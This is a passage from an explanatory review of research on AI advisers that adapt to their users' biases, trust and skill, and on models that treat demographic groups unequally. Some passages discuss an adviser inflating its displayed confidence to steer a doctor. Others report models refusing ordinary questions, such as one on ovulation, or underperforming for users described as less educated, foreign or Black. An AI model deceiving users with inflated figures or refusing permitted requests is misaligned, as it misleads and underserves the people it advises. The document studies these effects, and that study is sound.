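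Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the method with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It answered each science question ten times, recommended the most common answer and displayed that answer's share of the ten runs as its confidence. When trust was low, the system added the reasoning from a run that produced this answer. When trust was high, it added the reasoning from a run that produced the other answer, if there was one. Under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Accuracy at these moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%, again with 30 people in each group. This version has an advantage over arguments written on demand because the system raises a doubt only if the model's own answers disagree.

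The thresholds depend on how much a person trusts the AI, whether or not it deserves that trust. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. If a doctor rightly trusted a system that was correct 98% of the time, nearly all of its counter-explanations would be arguments against correct advice.

### Pauses

A pause gives the user time to think without adding any information. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this on laypeople with the calibrated AI. Participants whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could decide. This reduced total inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the recommendation instead appeared after a ten-second message that the AI was thinking. The AI did no extra reasoning during this time, and the message made little difference.

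The benefit of the pause makes the results for explanations harder to interpret. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, to encourage them to read it. If participants who saw a counter-explanation had the same wait, the wait may account for part of the counter-explanation's effect.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) suggests why pauses might work. It describes anchoring on an AI's answer as an adjustment that stops too early. A person starts from the AI's answer, moves away from it as she considers the evidence, and stops at the first estimate that seems plausible because going further takes effort. Stopping early can be a sensible way to save time, but a forced wait removes that saving because she cannot move on sooner by thinking less. This would also help explain why the "thinking" message failed, since people had no recommendation to reconsider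 while they waited.

Doctors and pilots already use similar techniques, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes these as cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual judgment so that people think analytically. It reports that they can reduce over-reliance on AI, but that people often find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. Using them only when needed could avoid much of this annoyance.

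To do that, it needs a sign that the user is about to over-rely. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked for such signs in how people worked with a chatbot. The researchers planted false information in the chatbot's answers and measured how much it influenced people's finished work. Users who relied too heavily might skim an answer and copy all of it, while more careful users read it thoroughly and copied only the relevant parts. However, some heavily over-reliant users hesitated and asked follow-up questions before adopting the answer. A system that treated every follow-up question as careful checking would therefore miss some of these users.

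### Choosing which reasons to show

An adviser can also predict which reasons will affect a particular decision. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An AI model gave recommendations that were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then commented on how each fact in the case, such as a person's education, might have affected the recommendation. These comments were GPT-4's interpretation and did not necessarily match how the first model had reached its recommendation.

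In a first experiment with 284 people, showing the comments all at once or one by one in random order did not significantly improve accuracy or reliance. Li and colleagues then used the data to model how a comment changes a person's likely decision. The model accounted for whether the person had clicked "agree" or "disagree" on earlier comments. It correctly predicted 74% of final decisions about income and 71% of those about reoffending.

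The system also needed a goal. It predicted what the person would have decided alone, combined this with the AI's recommendation, and treated the result as the target decision. It then measured how far each comment *r* would help:

gain(*r*) = log [P(target decision after *r*) / P(target decision before *r*)]

Suppose a user has a 40% chance of reaching the target decision. A comment on education would raise this to 60%, and one on age would raise it to 50%. The gains are log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and log 1.25 ≈ 0.22, so education is the better choice if the system shows only one comment. The full method also accounts for the comments that could follow, and stops when it predicts no further gain.

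In a second experiment, with 447 people on the income task and 397 on the reoffending task, the selected comments significantly reduced over-reliance compared with every other way of presenting the AI's advice, but did not significantly reduce under-reliance. On the income task, people who saw the selected comments were also significantly more accurate than those who saw the recommendation alone. On the reoffending task, they were more accurate than people who saw comments chosen in other ways, but Li and colleagues do not report a significant gain over the recommendation alone.

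The system showed fewer comments, about three per case on income compared with nearly five when people received them in random order. The smaller number did not explain the whole benefit, because the selected comments still led to higher accuracy when Li and colleagues gave the other groups the same number. Which side the comments took mattered more. On income, the first comment supported the AI's recommendation in 66% of cases where the system aimed to have the person accept it, but in only 5% of cases where it did not. The system thus selected comments to favor the decision it rated best, and it could have favored a worse decision in the same way.

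An explanation can instead address the mistake a user is likely to make. If a doctor probably suspects pneumonia, an adviser that recommends testing for a clot could explain why the symptoms fit a clot better, and leave out everything that fits both. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, with 628 people choosing exercises for others. A model predicted the answer an average person would give, and the explanation covered only the differences between that answer and the AI's.

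People who saw these explanations became better at doing the task on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is encouraging because Buçinca and colleagues' earlier attempt to adapt help to promote learning had little success. The evidence that the prediction itself mattered is weaker, because contrasting the AI's choice with a predicted human answer produced only marginally more learning than contrasting it with a random alternative. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that models of individual users might work better.

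### Changing the order of cases

Sometimes the anchor is the user's own recent decisions. An admissions officer who has just rejected ten weak applicants may be impressed by a borderline one she would have rejected after seeing ten strong ones. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, tried to predict this effect and counter it by changing which case a reviewer sees next.

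They studied 26,174 admissions decisions by 117 reviewers at a large American university. For ethical reasons, they tested the reordering on a less important task, in which 90 online workers read product reviews and decided whether the products interested them. The system had three parts:

- A classifier judged each case without knowing its position in the sequence.
- A neural network predicted the person's decisions from these judgments and the person's earlier decisions. Its internal state served as an estimate of how anchored the person was.
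- A reinforcement-learning system used that estimate to select the next case.

The learned order increased agreement with the correct answers by 7% compared with random order. A simple rule that alternated strong and weak cases, depending on the person's last decision, increased it by 3%. To measure anchoring, Echterhoff and colleagues correlated each decision with the number of decisions since the last positive one. The correlation was −0.22 with random order, −0.20 with the simple rule and −0.15 with the better of two learned orders.

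Both measures have problems. The "correct" answer was whether the original reviewer had liked the product, but the workers were saying whether it interested them, so a worker with no interest in a highly praised romance novel could be marked wrong without having made a mistake. The correlation could also arise without anchoring, because a strict reviewer has longer runs of rejections and is more likely to reject the next case. The better agreement still suggests that order affected decisions, but the size of the anchoring effect is uncertain.

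Reordering is still attractive because each case looks the same as before and the reviewer receives no extra advice. But it requires a queue of cases that can wait, which an admissions office has but an emergency department often doesn't.

### Giving an answer or asking a question

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested whether a chatbot could counter biases unrelated to trust in AI. The online experiment, described in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), involved 3,793 adults in the UK and US. One group had no chatbot, a second could use one if they wished, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to consult a chatbot, but theirs was instructed to ask open-ended questions instead of giving answers. All three versions of the chatbot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

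In the sunk-cost question, the participant had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and a library then offered a better room for free. Some participants had paid the hotel a nonrefundable $300, while others had paid a $30 deposit and would have to pay another $270 to use the room. Without the chatbot, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid the full $300. Some of this gap may not be bias, because people who had paid only the deposit could save $270 by choosing the library.

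The outcome-bias question asked participants to imagine driving a taxi to an airport. One route made drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%. In the scenario, participants had taken the better route, and the passenger had either caught the flight or missed it. The decoy question offered an online magazine subscription for $59 or a print-and-online one for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which made the print-and-online subscription look like a bargain.

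The table shows how much each question's manipulation changed people's choices, in percentage points, based on BIT's regression estimates.

| What changed | No chatbot | Optional | Required | Required, questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people kept the hotel after paying $300 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| More people chose the worse route after a missed flight | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Fewer people chose the cheap subscription when the decoy appeared | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

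Requiring people to consult the ordinary chatbot significantly reduced the first two effects. The reflective version did not significantly reduce them, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

On the decoy question, the ordinary chatbot made the bias worse. BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why. When the decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that the decoy pushed people towards the $125 bundle, and then recommend that bundle as the most logical choice. Recognising the bias was not enough to counter it, because the chatbot still compared the bundle with the decoy, which is the comparison a decoy is meant to prompt. When the decoy was absent, the chatbot could mistake the expensive option for a pricing trick and steer people towards the cheap one.

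The fourth question tested anchoring. Participants first said whether more or fewer babies are born in the US each day than a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the number themselves. The correct answer is about 9,900. Without a chatbot, the higher figure raised the median estimate by about 24,000. When people had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the higher figure raised the estimate by only 2,000. The reflective version produced no significant change.

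These results do not show the value of modelling the user, because the chatbot had information about which question a person was answering but not about that person's biases. Unequal drop-out also weakens the comparison. In the group without a chatbot, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% of those required to use the ordinary version and 65% of those required to use the reflective one. Those who finished differed from those who left, and BIT calculates that in the worst case some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The comparison between the two required versions is more reliable, since they took about the same time and had similar drop-out rates.

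The benefit also did not last. When BIT later removed the chatbot and asked everyone about a decoy in gym prices and a cinema ticket they had already paid for, the groups showed no significant differences. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people learned, but tested them on the same task they had practised.

### When the user lacks a fact

The anchoring question is the clearest example of how an answer can help more than a prompt to reflect. Someone who examines her assumptions still won't learn how many babies are born each day. If a chatbot tells her the number, she can rely on that instead of the random figure.

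In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that facts also mattered most in changing beliefs that many researchers had thought resistant to evidence. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why, and rated their belief before and after an AI argued against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 people, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent one tailored message instead of having a conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

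The AI answered the reasons each participant had given, so it came close to being a chatbot that identifies a person's error and responds to it. However, no version gave everyone the same facts, so the experiments do not show how much the tailoring contributed.

Supplying an answer has an obvious risk, which a simple calculation can make precise. Suppose a user is right with probability *h* without help and *h′* after reflecting. An adviser is right with probability *q*, and she adopts its answer with probability *f* whether or not it is right. Giving the answer is better than prompting reflection if

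*f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × *h* > *h′*

For example, suppose reflection would raise her accuracy from 40% to 50%, and she adopts the adviser's answer 70% of the time. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, seeing its answer raises her accuracy to 75%. If it is right only half the time, her accuracy rises only to 47%, and she would do better to reflect. When reflection does not improve her accuracy, as with the number of births, seeing the answer is better than reflecting whenever the adviser is more accurate than she is.

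An experiment on savings plans, which the University of Bayreuth (2026) reported in August, illustrates the risk. Participants chose between two providers whose fees were hard to compare, and earned more if they picked the one that was cheaper overall. The researchers controlled whether the advisers gave correct or biased recommendations, and found that AI advice helped only when it was correct.

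The right help therefore depends on why the user is going wrong. A user who lacks a fact needs to be told it. If she has the evidence but is too quick to accept the AI's view, a pause or a reason for doubt gives her a chance to use it. If she distrusts good advice, reasons in its favour may persuade her to consider it. Reflection is not always enough, even when the user has the relevant facts. The Behavioural Insights Team's taxi question gave people both routes' records, and a direct answer still did more than open-ended questions. An assistant can also combine a question with information. For example, the team suggested asking an investor whether they would like to see the risks as well.

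Whether an intervention helps is harder to judge when the right choice depends on the person's values. BIT also asked participants whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by diverting a train or by pushing a man in front of it. Among participants who considered the diversion first, those who used the reflective chatbot answered the two cases more similarly. They may have noticed an inconsistency, or the chatbot's questions may have led them to overlook a moral difference between diverting a train and using a man's body to stop it.

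## How users change when the advice adapts to them

A user model describes a person as she was when the system collected its data. As she keeps using the system, she may get better at the task, learn where the advice tends to fail, or notice that the system is adjusting what it shows her. Any of these can change how she responds to the same message. An adviser that keeps its first estimate may then correct a bias she no longer has or use a correction that no longer works.

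### When inflated confidence stops working

Consider again the doctor who gives an AI's evidence half its proper weight, and who therefore has to see 94% to respond correctly to a scan that justifies 80%. In odds, the system shows her 16 instead of 4, and she takes the square root. Suppose she learns from experience that "94%" means 80%. She now converts the 16 back to 4, takes the square root as before, and multiplies her prior odds by 2:

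3/7 × 2 = 6/7, or a probability of 46%

This is the estimate she would have reached if the system had shown 80% in the first place, and she again leaves the patient untreated.

The system could inflate the figure further. To have the intended effect on her now, it would have to show odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1, or 99.6%. Once she had learned that scale too, it would need 4⁸ = 65,536 to 1, or 99.998%. Rounded to whole percentages, true values of 80% and 90% would both appear as 100% already at the first step, so she could no longer tell a likely clot from a very likely one.

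How soon a doctor notices that the aid's 94% figure is too high depends on how often she learns whether the patient had a clot. If half of the patients scanned have one, the aid is right in 80% of the cases it marks 94%, so it typically makes four errors in 20 such cases. If the 94% figure were accurate, four or more errors would occur only about 3% of the time, so four errors would give her good reason to be suspicious. A doctor who sees several such cases a week and always learns the outcome could collect 20 outcomes in a month or two. One who sees a single case a month and learns half of the outcomes would need more than three years.

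People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they get quick feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to predict from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. One version of the AI was overconfident, typically showing about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. People who saw it predicted correctly in 55% of the first ten trials and 87% of the last ten. The task favoured learning, because an ideal observer could have scored 97% from the confidence figures alone. When high confidence instead meant low accuracy, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

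However, the doctor may not fully return to giving the AI half weight. In Li and Steyvers' model, a sensitivity of 1 means that people take differences in confidence at face value. Sensitivity started at about 0.5 and rose to nearly 3 in all three versions of the experiment in which higher confidence meant higher accuracy, where the confidence figures were very informative. If the doctor gave the AI half weight because she read "80%" as 67%, experience could teach her what the figure means, and an unadjusted 80% would then be enough. If she did it because she overrates her own reading of the symptoms, learning about the AI would not help. The experiment can't separate these cases, because its participants had no useful evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's.

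An adviser's inflated confidence can keep persuading users who never learn whether its advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions with an adviser, in most cases a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answers along the way, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of wrong answers did not make people less likely to follow the model. Even with feedback, a model in the first experiment that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of participants on a fifth question they had been unsure about.

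Participants were also poor at working out why the model was wrong. Those who had encountered the consistently wrong model rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. A doctor who notices that an aid's figures run high may also be unable to tell whether the aid is badly calibrated or is inflating them for her. She could find out by comparing screens with a colleague who sees 80% for the same scan. But if she then discounts too much and treats 94% as 70%, she will put the chance of a clot at 40%. That is further from the correct 63% than her estimate would have been if the system had shown her the honest figure.

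### The help people see first

People also form habits suited to the help they have been getting. Swaroop and colleagues found signs of this in an exploratory analysis of participants they had not classified as over-reliers. The table shows how often these participants accepted wrong recommendations in the second half of the session.

| Help received | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Random help for ten minutes, then the personalised policy | 22% |
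| Random help for about six minutes, then the personalised policy | 41% |
| Random help throughout | 18% |

Longer exposure to the random mix seems to have taught people to check the AI's answers. Among those who switched early, some checked, some ignored the AI and others accepted whatever it recommended. The policy alone does not explain the 41%, because the first group had the same policy. The way Swaroop and colleagues classified people does not explain it either, because they used the same two probe questions for the second and third groups. However, the first group comes from a separate experiment, and the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance.

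Careful participants who received the over-reliers' policy, which withheld the AI's recommendation whenever it was wrong, formed a different habit. They accepted 61% of the second-best recommendations it still showed. They worked quickly, lost little accuracy and rated the AI more helpful than participants with any other policy did.

This habit is sensible only while the policy stays the same. If the system later classifies such a user as careful enough to see its uncertain recommendations, she would meet wrong advice after learning that whatever it shows is safe to accept. Swaroop and colleagues' analysis suggests that people do not readily change their approach later in a session, so a system that switches policy midway may need to announce the change and let the user practise. Adapting early can also leave people less time to learn to check the advice. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that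 the system could record the help each user has seen and estimate whether she is checking the AI, ignoring it or simply accepting its answers.

### Advising someone who is learning

If a system can predict how a user will learn, it can plan for the change. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor will run. The doctor interprets the results using her own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a test's true weight in predicting the disease is *a*, and she gives it a weight of *h*, running it reduces the expected squared error of her prediction by

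*a*² − (*a* − *h*)²

The term *a*² is what the test would contribute if she read it correctly, and (*a* − *h*)² is what she loses by misreading it. In their example there are three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Value now | Value once she has learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should choose tests 2 and 3, which leave an error of 0.0925. Adding test 1, the most informative, would raise the error to 0.2525 because the doctor greatly overestimates its importance. If she learns a test's true weight by using it once, however, her error with all three tests falls to zero from the second patient onwards. Without test 1, it falls only to 0.09. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with only two, so letting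 her learn from test 1 gives a lower total by the third patient.

The algorithm therefore has to choose between the best decision now and better decisions later. The better choice depends on how quickly the doctor learns and how much future patients count. If each patient counts *δ* times as much as the one before, the model's formulas imply that test 1 is worth teaching to this fast learner when *δ* is above 0.64. If each use closed only a tenth of the gap between her weight and the true one, *δ* would have to exceed about 0.90.

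Noti and colleagues also prove that the algorithm never needs to change its selection of tests as the doctor improves, because if a test is worth teaching, waiting only delays the benefit. Human teachers often begin with easier material, usually because it prepares students for harder material, but in this model learning one test does not make another easier to learn.

The total also doesn't show which patients are worse off while the doctor learns. Running no tests would leave an error of 0.14, so the first patient does worse with all three tests than with none. A hospital could avoid this by teaching the new test on closed cases. The model also assumes that each use of a test brings the doctor closer to the truth, which is doubtful if she seldom learns what was wrong with the patient.

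### Skill with and without the adviser

Experiments on real learners are less encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues had little success in choosing help that promotes learning, and some kinds of help may hinder it. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again. The AI was always right, and on request it revealed the position of either one object or three.

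Wu and colleagues matched people who used the AI with people who started at a similar level but did not use it. Those who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later did worse than their matches when working alone. They placed 4.15 objects correctly per puzzle instead of 4.99, and took 116 seconds instead of 78. Lighter users did about as well as their matches. People chose how much help to request, so the heavy users may have been less motivated to begin with.

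The comparison between kinds of AI is more reliable, because Wu and colleagues assigned them at random. On average, the AI that revealed three positions did not affect how well people later worked alone. The AI that revealed one position gave no benefit while it was available, and its users did somewhat worse afterward than people who had no AI, though the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.08). A small hint may interrupt someone's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

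The more informative AI also seemed to widen the gap between stronger and weaker participants. The weaker half asked for help on 37% of the puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger half, and asked sooner. They were also slightly more likely to say they had found a strategy. An adviser that responded to requests and self-assessments would therefore give the most help to people who might learn more from working alone. It might also treat their reports of progress as evidence that they were learning.

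Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025). In three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and it raised their accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

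MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both figures come from items that people judged just after using the chatbot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Fatigue or a temporary loss of vigilance could explain much of the larger decline. The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, so it does not establish that the chatbot caused a lasting loss of skill.

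Rani and colleagues examined which conversational strategies correlated with better detection of fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new items afterwards (0.29). When it asked how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards (−0.42). Danry told MIT News that an AI that gives direct answers is more likely to foster reliance, while one that asks questions engages people in learning but works more slowly.

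The correlations only weakly support that advice. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before the chatbot had said anything in a session. The chatbot reinforced correct first answers and argued against wrong ones, so people who were already good at the task may simply have had different conversations. Rani and colleagues also tested many strategies, and the correlation between guiding questions and accuracy after the conversation was only just significant (*p* = 0.047). The result for confidence questions matters for any adviser that builds its user model by asking them, although Srinivasan and Thomason found that asking for trust ratings changed people's behaviour very little.

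### Users who steer the system

A user who understands how an adviser adapts can try to get the help she prefers. A doctor in a hurry could always report moderate trust to Srinivasan and Thomason's adviser to avoid its explanations and the wait that came with them. Under Noti and Chen's policy, someone who always wanted to see the algorithm's prediction could enter an absurd first estimate and correct it afterwards.

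Even probe questions can reward this behaviour. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, the policy for over-reliers suited careful participants so well that a careful participant who knew the rules would have had a reason to fail both probes on purpose. But participants did not know which puzzles were probes.

These incentives follow from the systems' rules, but the experiments were not designed to measure whether people act on them, so how common such behaviour would be is unknown. People who use a system for months and discuss it with colleagues would have more chance to work out its rules than participants in a short experiment.

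A designer can penalize misreporting. If Noti and Chen's system also scored the first estimate, a user who believed the risk was 30% but entered 100% would lower her expected quadratic score on that estimate from 0.79 to 0.30. A designer can also penalize asking for help. Wu and colleagues gave participants one point for a solved puzzle, but only 0.8 if they had used the AI. Leaving aside any time saved, asking was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than a quarter, for example from 60% to above 75%. People with the less informative AI still asked for help on 22% of the puzzles, so a penalty does not guarantee that users will ask only when it is worthwhile.

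### Checking that the model still fits

A system can start by checking whether it still predicts the user's decisions as well as it did before. If its predictions used to be right 80% of the time, chance alone would rarely push their accuracy below about 69% over 50 decisions, so a larger drop suggests that she has changed. To learn how she has changed, the system has to measure her responses to right and wrong advice separately, which requires known outcomes or an occasional probe. It also needs some cases that she decides without help. Rani and colleagues' results suggest placing these cases at the start of a session, since her accuracy just after using an AI may reflect a temporary effect.

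The system could also ask her how often the AI is right when it shows 94%. If she answers 80%, she has realized the figure is inflated. If she answers 94% and now gives the AI full weight, the inflation is making her overconfident. A designer might be tempted to inflate the figure further in the first case, but should show the accurate figure in the second.

None of these measurements shows whether a different form of help would now suit her better. To find out, the system has to keep trying alternatives, as Modiste does. Even with her accuracy under her usual help already established at 70%, the system would need about 140 trial cases to reliably detect an improvement to 80%. At one case per working day, that would take more than six months, and she might have changed again by then.

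## Errors and unequal treatment caused by a wrong picture of the user

A user model can be wrong from the start or become outdated. An adviser that acts on a wrong user model can give the user a bias she did not have, or give her worse answers than it gives other people.

### When a test flags the wrong people

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 users over-rely on an aid, and a test classifies both over-reliers and careful users correctly 90% of the time. The test will flag 180 over-reliers and 80 careful users, so about 31% of the flags will be wrong. If half of the users over-relied, only 10% of the flags would be wrong. In a department of specialists where only 5% over-relied, 68% would be wrong. Swaroop and colleagues used a median split, which put half of their participants in each group, so the accuracy of their probe questions is a poor guide to how many flags would be wrong where over-reliance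 is rarer.

On cases where the AI had low confidence, advice lowered the over-reliant doctor's accuracy from 55% to 50% and raised the careful doctor's from 55% to 67.5%. Wrongly withholding advice from the careful doctor therefore loses 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, while wrongly giving it to the over-reliant doctor loses 5. The table shows the average loss, compared with classifying every user correctly, if all users resemble one of these two doctors.

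| Policy | Loss if 20% over-rely | Loss if 50% over-rely |
|---|---|---|
| Advise everyone | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Withhold advice after one flag | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Withhold advice after two independent flags | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

When 20% of users over-rely on advice, withholding it after a single flag is slightly worse than not testing anyone. Given the harm from each kind of error, withholding advice helps only if the chance that the user over-relies is above 71%, and one flag raises that chance only to 69%. A second flag raises it to 95% if the two tests are independent, so a system can do better by treating everyone alike until it has enough evidence. But the tests may not be independent, since a careful doctor who fails one because she is tired may fail the next for the same reason.

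### Private information that looks like bias

Even a system that measures a user's behaviour accurately can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose an aid uses the records of 20 patients to estimate that each has a 70% chance of a clot. The doctor has noticed another cause for their symptoms that isn't in the records. She gives the aid's estimate full weight, combines it with what she saw, and correctly arrives at 35%. She treats none of them, and about 13 of her 20 decisions are right. Using the records alone, the system would estimate that only 6 were right and classify her as under-reliant.

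Squaring the displayed odds was the right correction for the doctor who gave the system's evidence half weight. If the system then makes the same correction for this doctor, it displays 84% instead of 70%. She combines the higher figure with her own evidence, arrives at 56%, and treats patients she had been right not to treat.

The outcomes could reveal the system's mistake. If she had no extra information, about 14 of the 20 patients would have a clot, and the chance of finding 7 or fewer would be about 0.1%. In court, some outcomes are never observed. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees him and hears the lawyers, while a risk-assessment algorithm uses only recorded facts. If she releases someone it rates as high-risk, the court can find out whether he keeps to the terms. But if she detains someone it rates as low-risk, nobody learns what he would have done,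 so her caution could be either bias or good judgment.

A user's private information may also help with only some decisions. The merchants' overrides, for example, raised profits on some products and lowered them on others. A system that records only how often a user rejects its advice would miss this difference.

A user can also look biased because the benchmark is wrong. *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) gives the example of heart disease, which doctors have historically underdiagnosed in women. A model trained on their diagnoses can learn to miss it in women as well. A doctor who correctly suspects the disease in more of her female patients will keep disagreeing with the model, and an adviser that treats the model's answers as correct will treat her disagreement as bias. Checking her diagnoses against past records would not help, because the records contain the same error.

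### Guessing who the user is

A system with little record of a user's behaviour might predict her biases from the sort of person she seems to be. Language models can guess a good deal about people from ordinary conversations. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), the open model Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's age bracket (F1 score 0.51), gender (0.76) and country (0.86) from sanitised ChatGPT histories. The model's explanations repeatedly relied on stereotypes, and it made more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

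A model may also be confident in a wrong guess. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models and found that several treated a writer's style as a sign of age. On an item designed so that style and age conflicted, the models that made this error most severely reported 73–88% confidence. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Low reported confidence from such a model would therefore be a poor guide to when a system should stop personalising.

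Even a correct guess about a user's age or gender may reveal little about how they use advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed at least a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The earlier studies that Swaroop and colleagues cite found no such link, but the result still gives designers a reason not to rely on demographic traits.

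### Worse answers for some users

Language models can give different answers to the same factual question depending on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three models from that year on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They put a short user biography before each question. In one test, they used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table shows how many science questions each model answered correctly.

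| User's biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude did far worse when the user was both Iranian and less educated, while GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, even that of a highly educated American, so much of its decline may have come from the irrelevant text rather than a stereotype. On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users whose biographies suggested little education or weak English.

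Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. It declined to tell one user when ovulation usually occurs, on the grounds that the question was unrelated to interests such as fishing and folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects, and that people don't usually introduce themselves this way.

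Newer models have shown related problems. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested emotional understanding in 15 models, with questions such as how a man named Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion. The correct answer did not depend on the user, but the system prompt contained a profile of either an advantaged user, such as a wealthy and well-connected one, or a disadvantaged one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.8%, 81.6% and 76.6% under the same conditions. Adding either kind of profile lowered Claude's score by more than the 2.7-point gap between the two kinds. The test had only 33 questions. Four models showed no significant change, and GPT-OSS 20B did better with profiles.

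Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a request to complete a sentence when the user said he was a Black man than when he said he was a white man. However, about 98% of the refusals across the experiment were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than explicit refusals on policy grounds. The other model they tested never refused.

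How researchers reveal a user's identity to a model affects the bias they find. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways, including names, direct statements and past conversations. Changing the cue could change which groups a model appeared to treat differently, and direct statements produced more bias than subtler cues. Experiments with written biographies may therefore overstate the bias faced by users who never describe themselves.

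Those users still reveal something through their writing. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They rated five aspects of each request, such as vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4. For the aspects they kept in the analysis, each extra point was associated with answers that were 0.04–0.14 points better on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times larger. If the relation is linear, improving one aspect from the lowest level to the highest could therefore matter up to twice as much as a tenfold increase in model size.

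The models may have been responding to the request rather than judging the writer, though. One of the aspects measured was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any adviser less to work with. Zhou and colleagues also used another language model to rate the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) offers another explanation for such gaps. Training data contain too much text from native English speakers in wealthy Western countries and too little from others, so a model can serve some users worse without having any explicit picture of them.

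### Memories that distort facts

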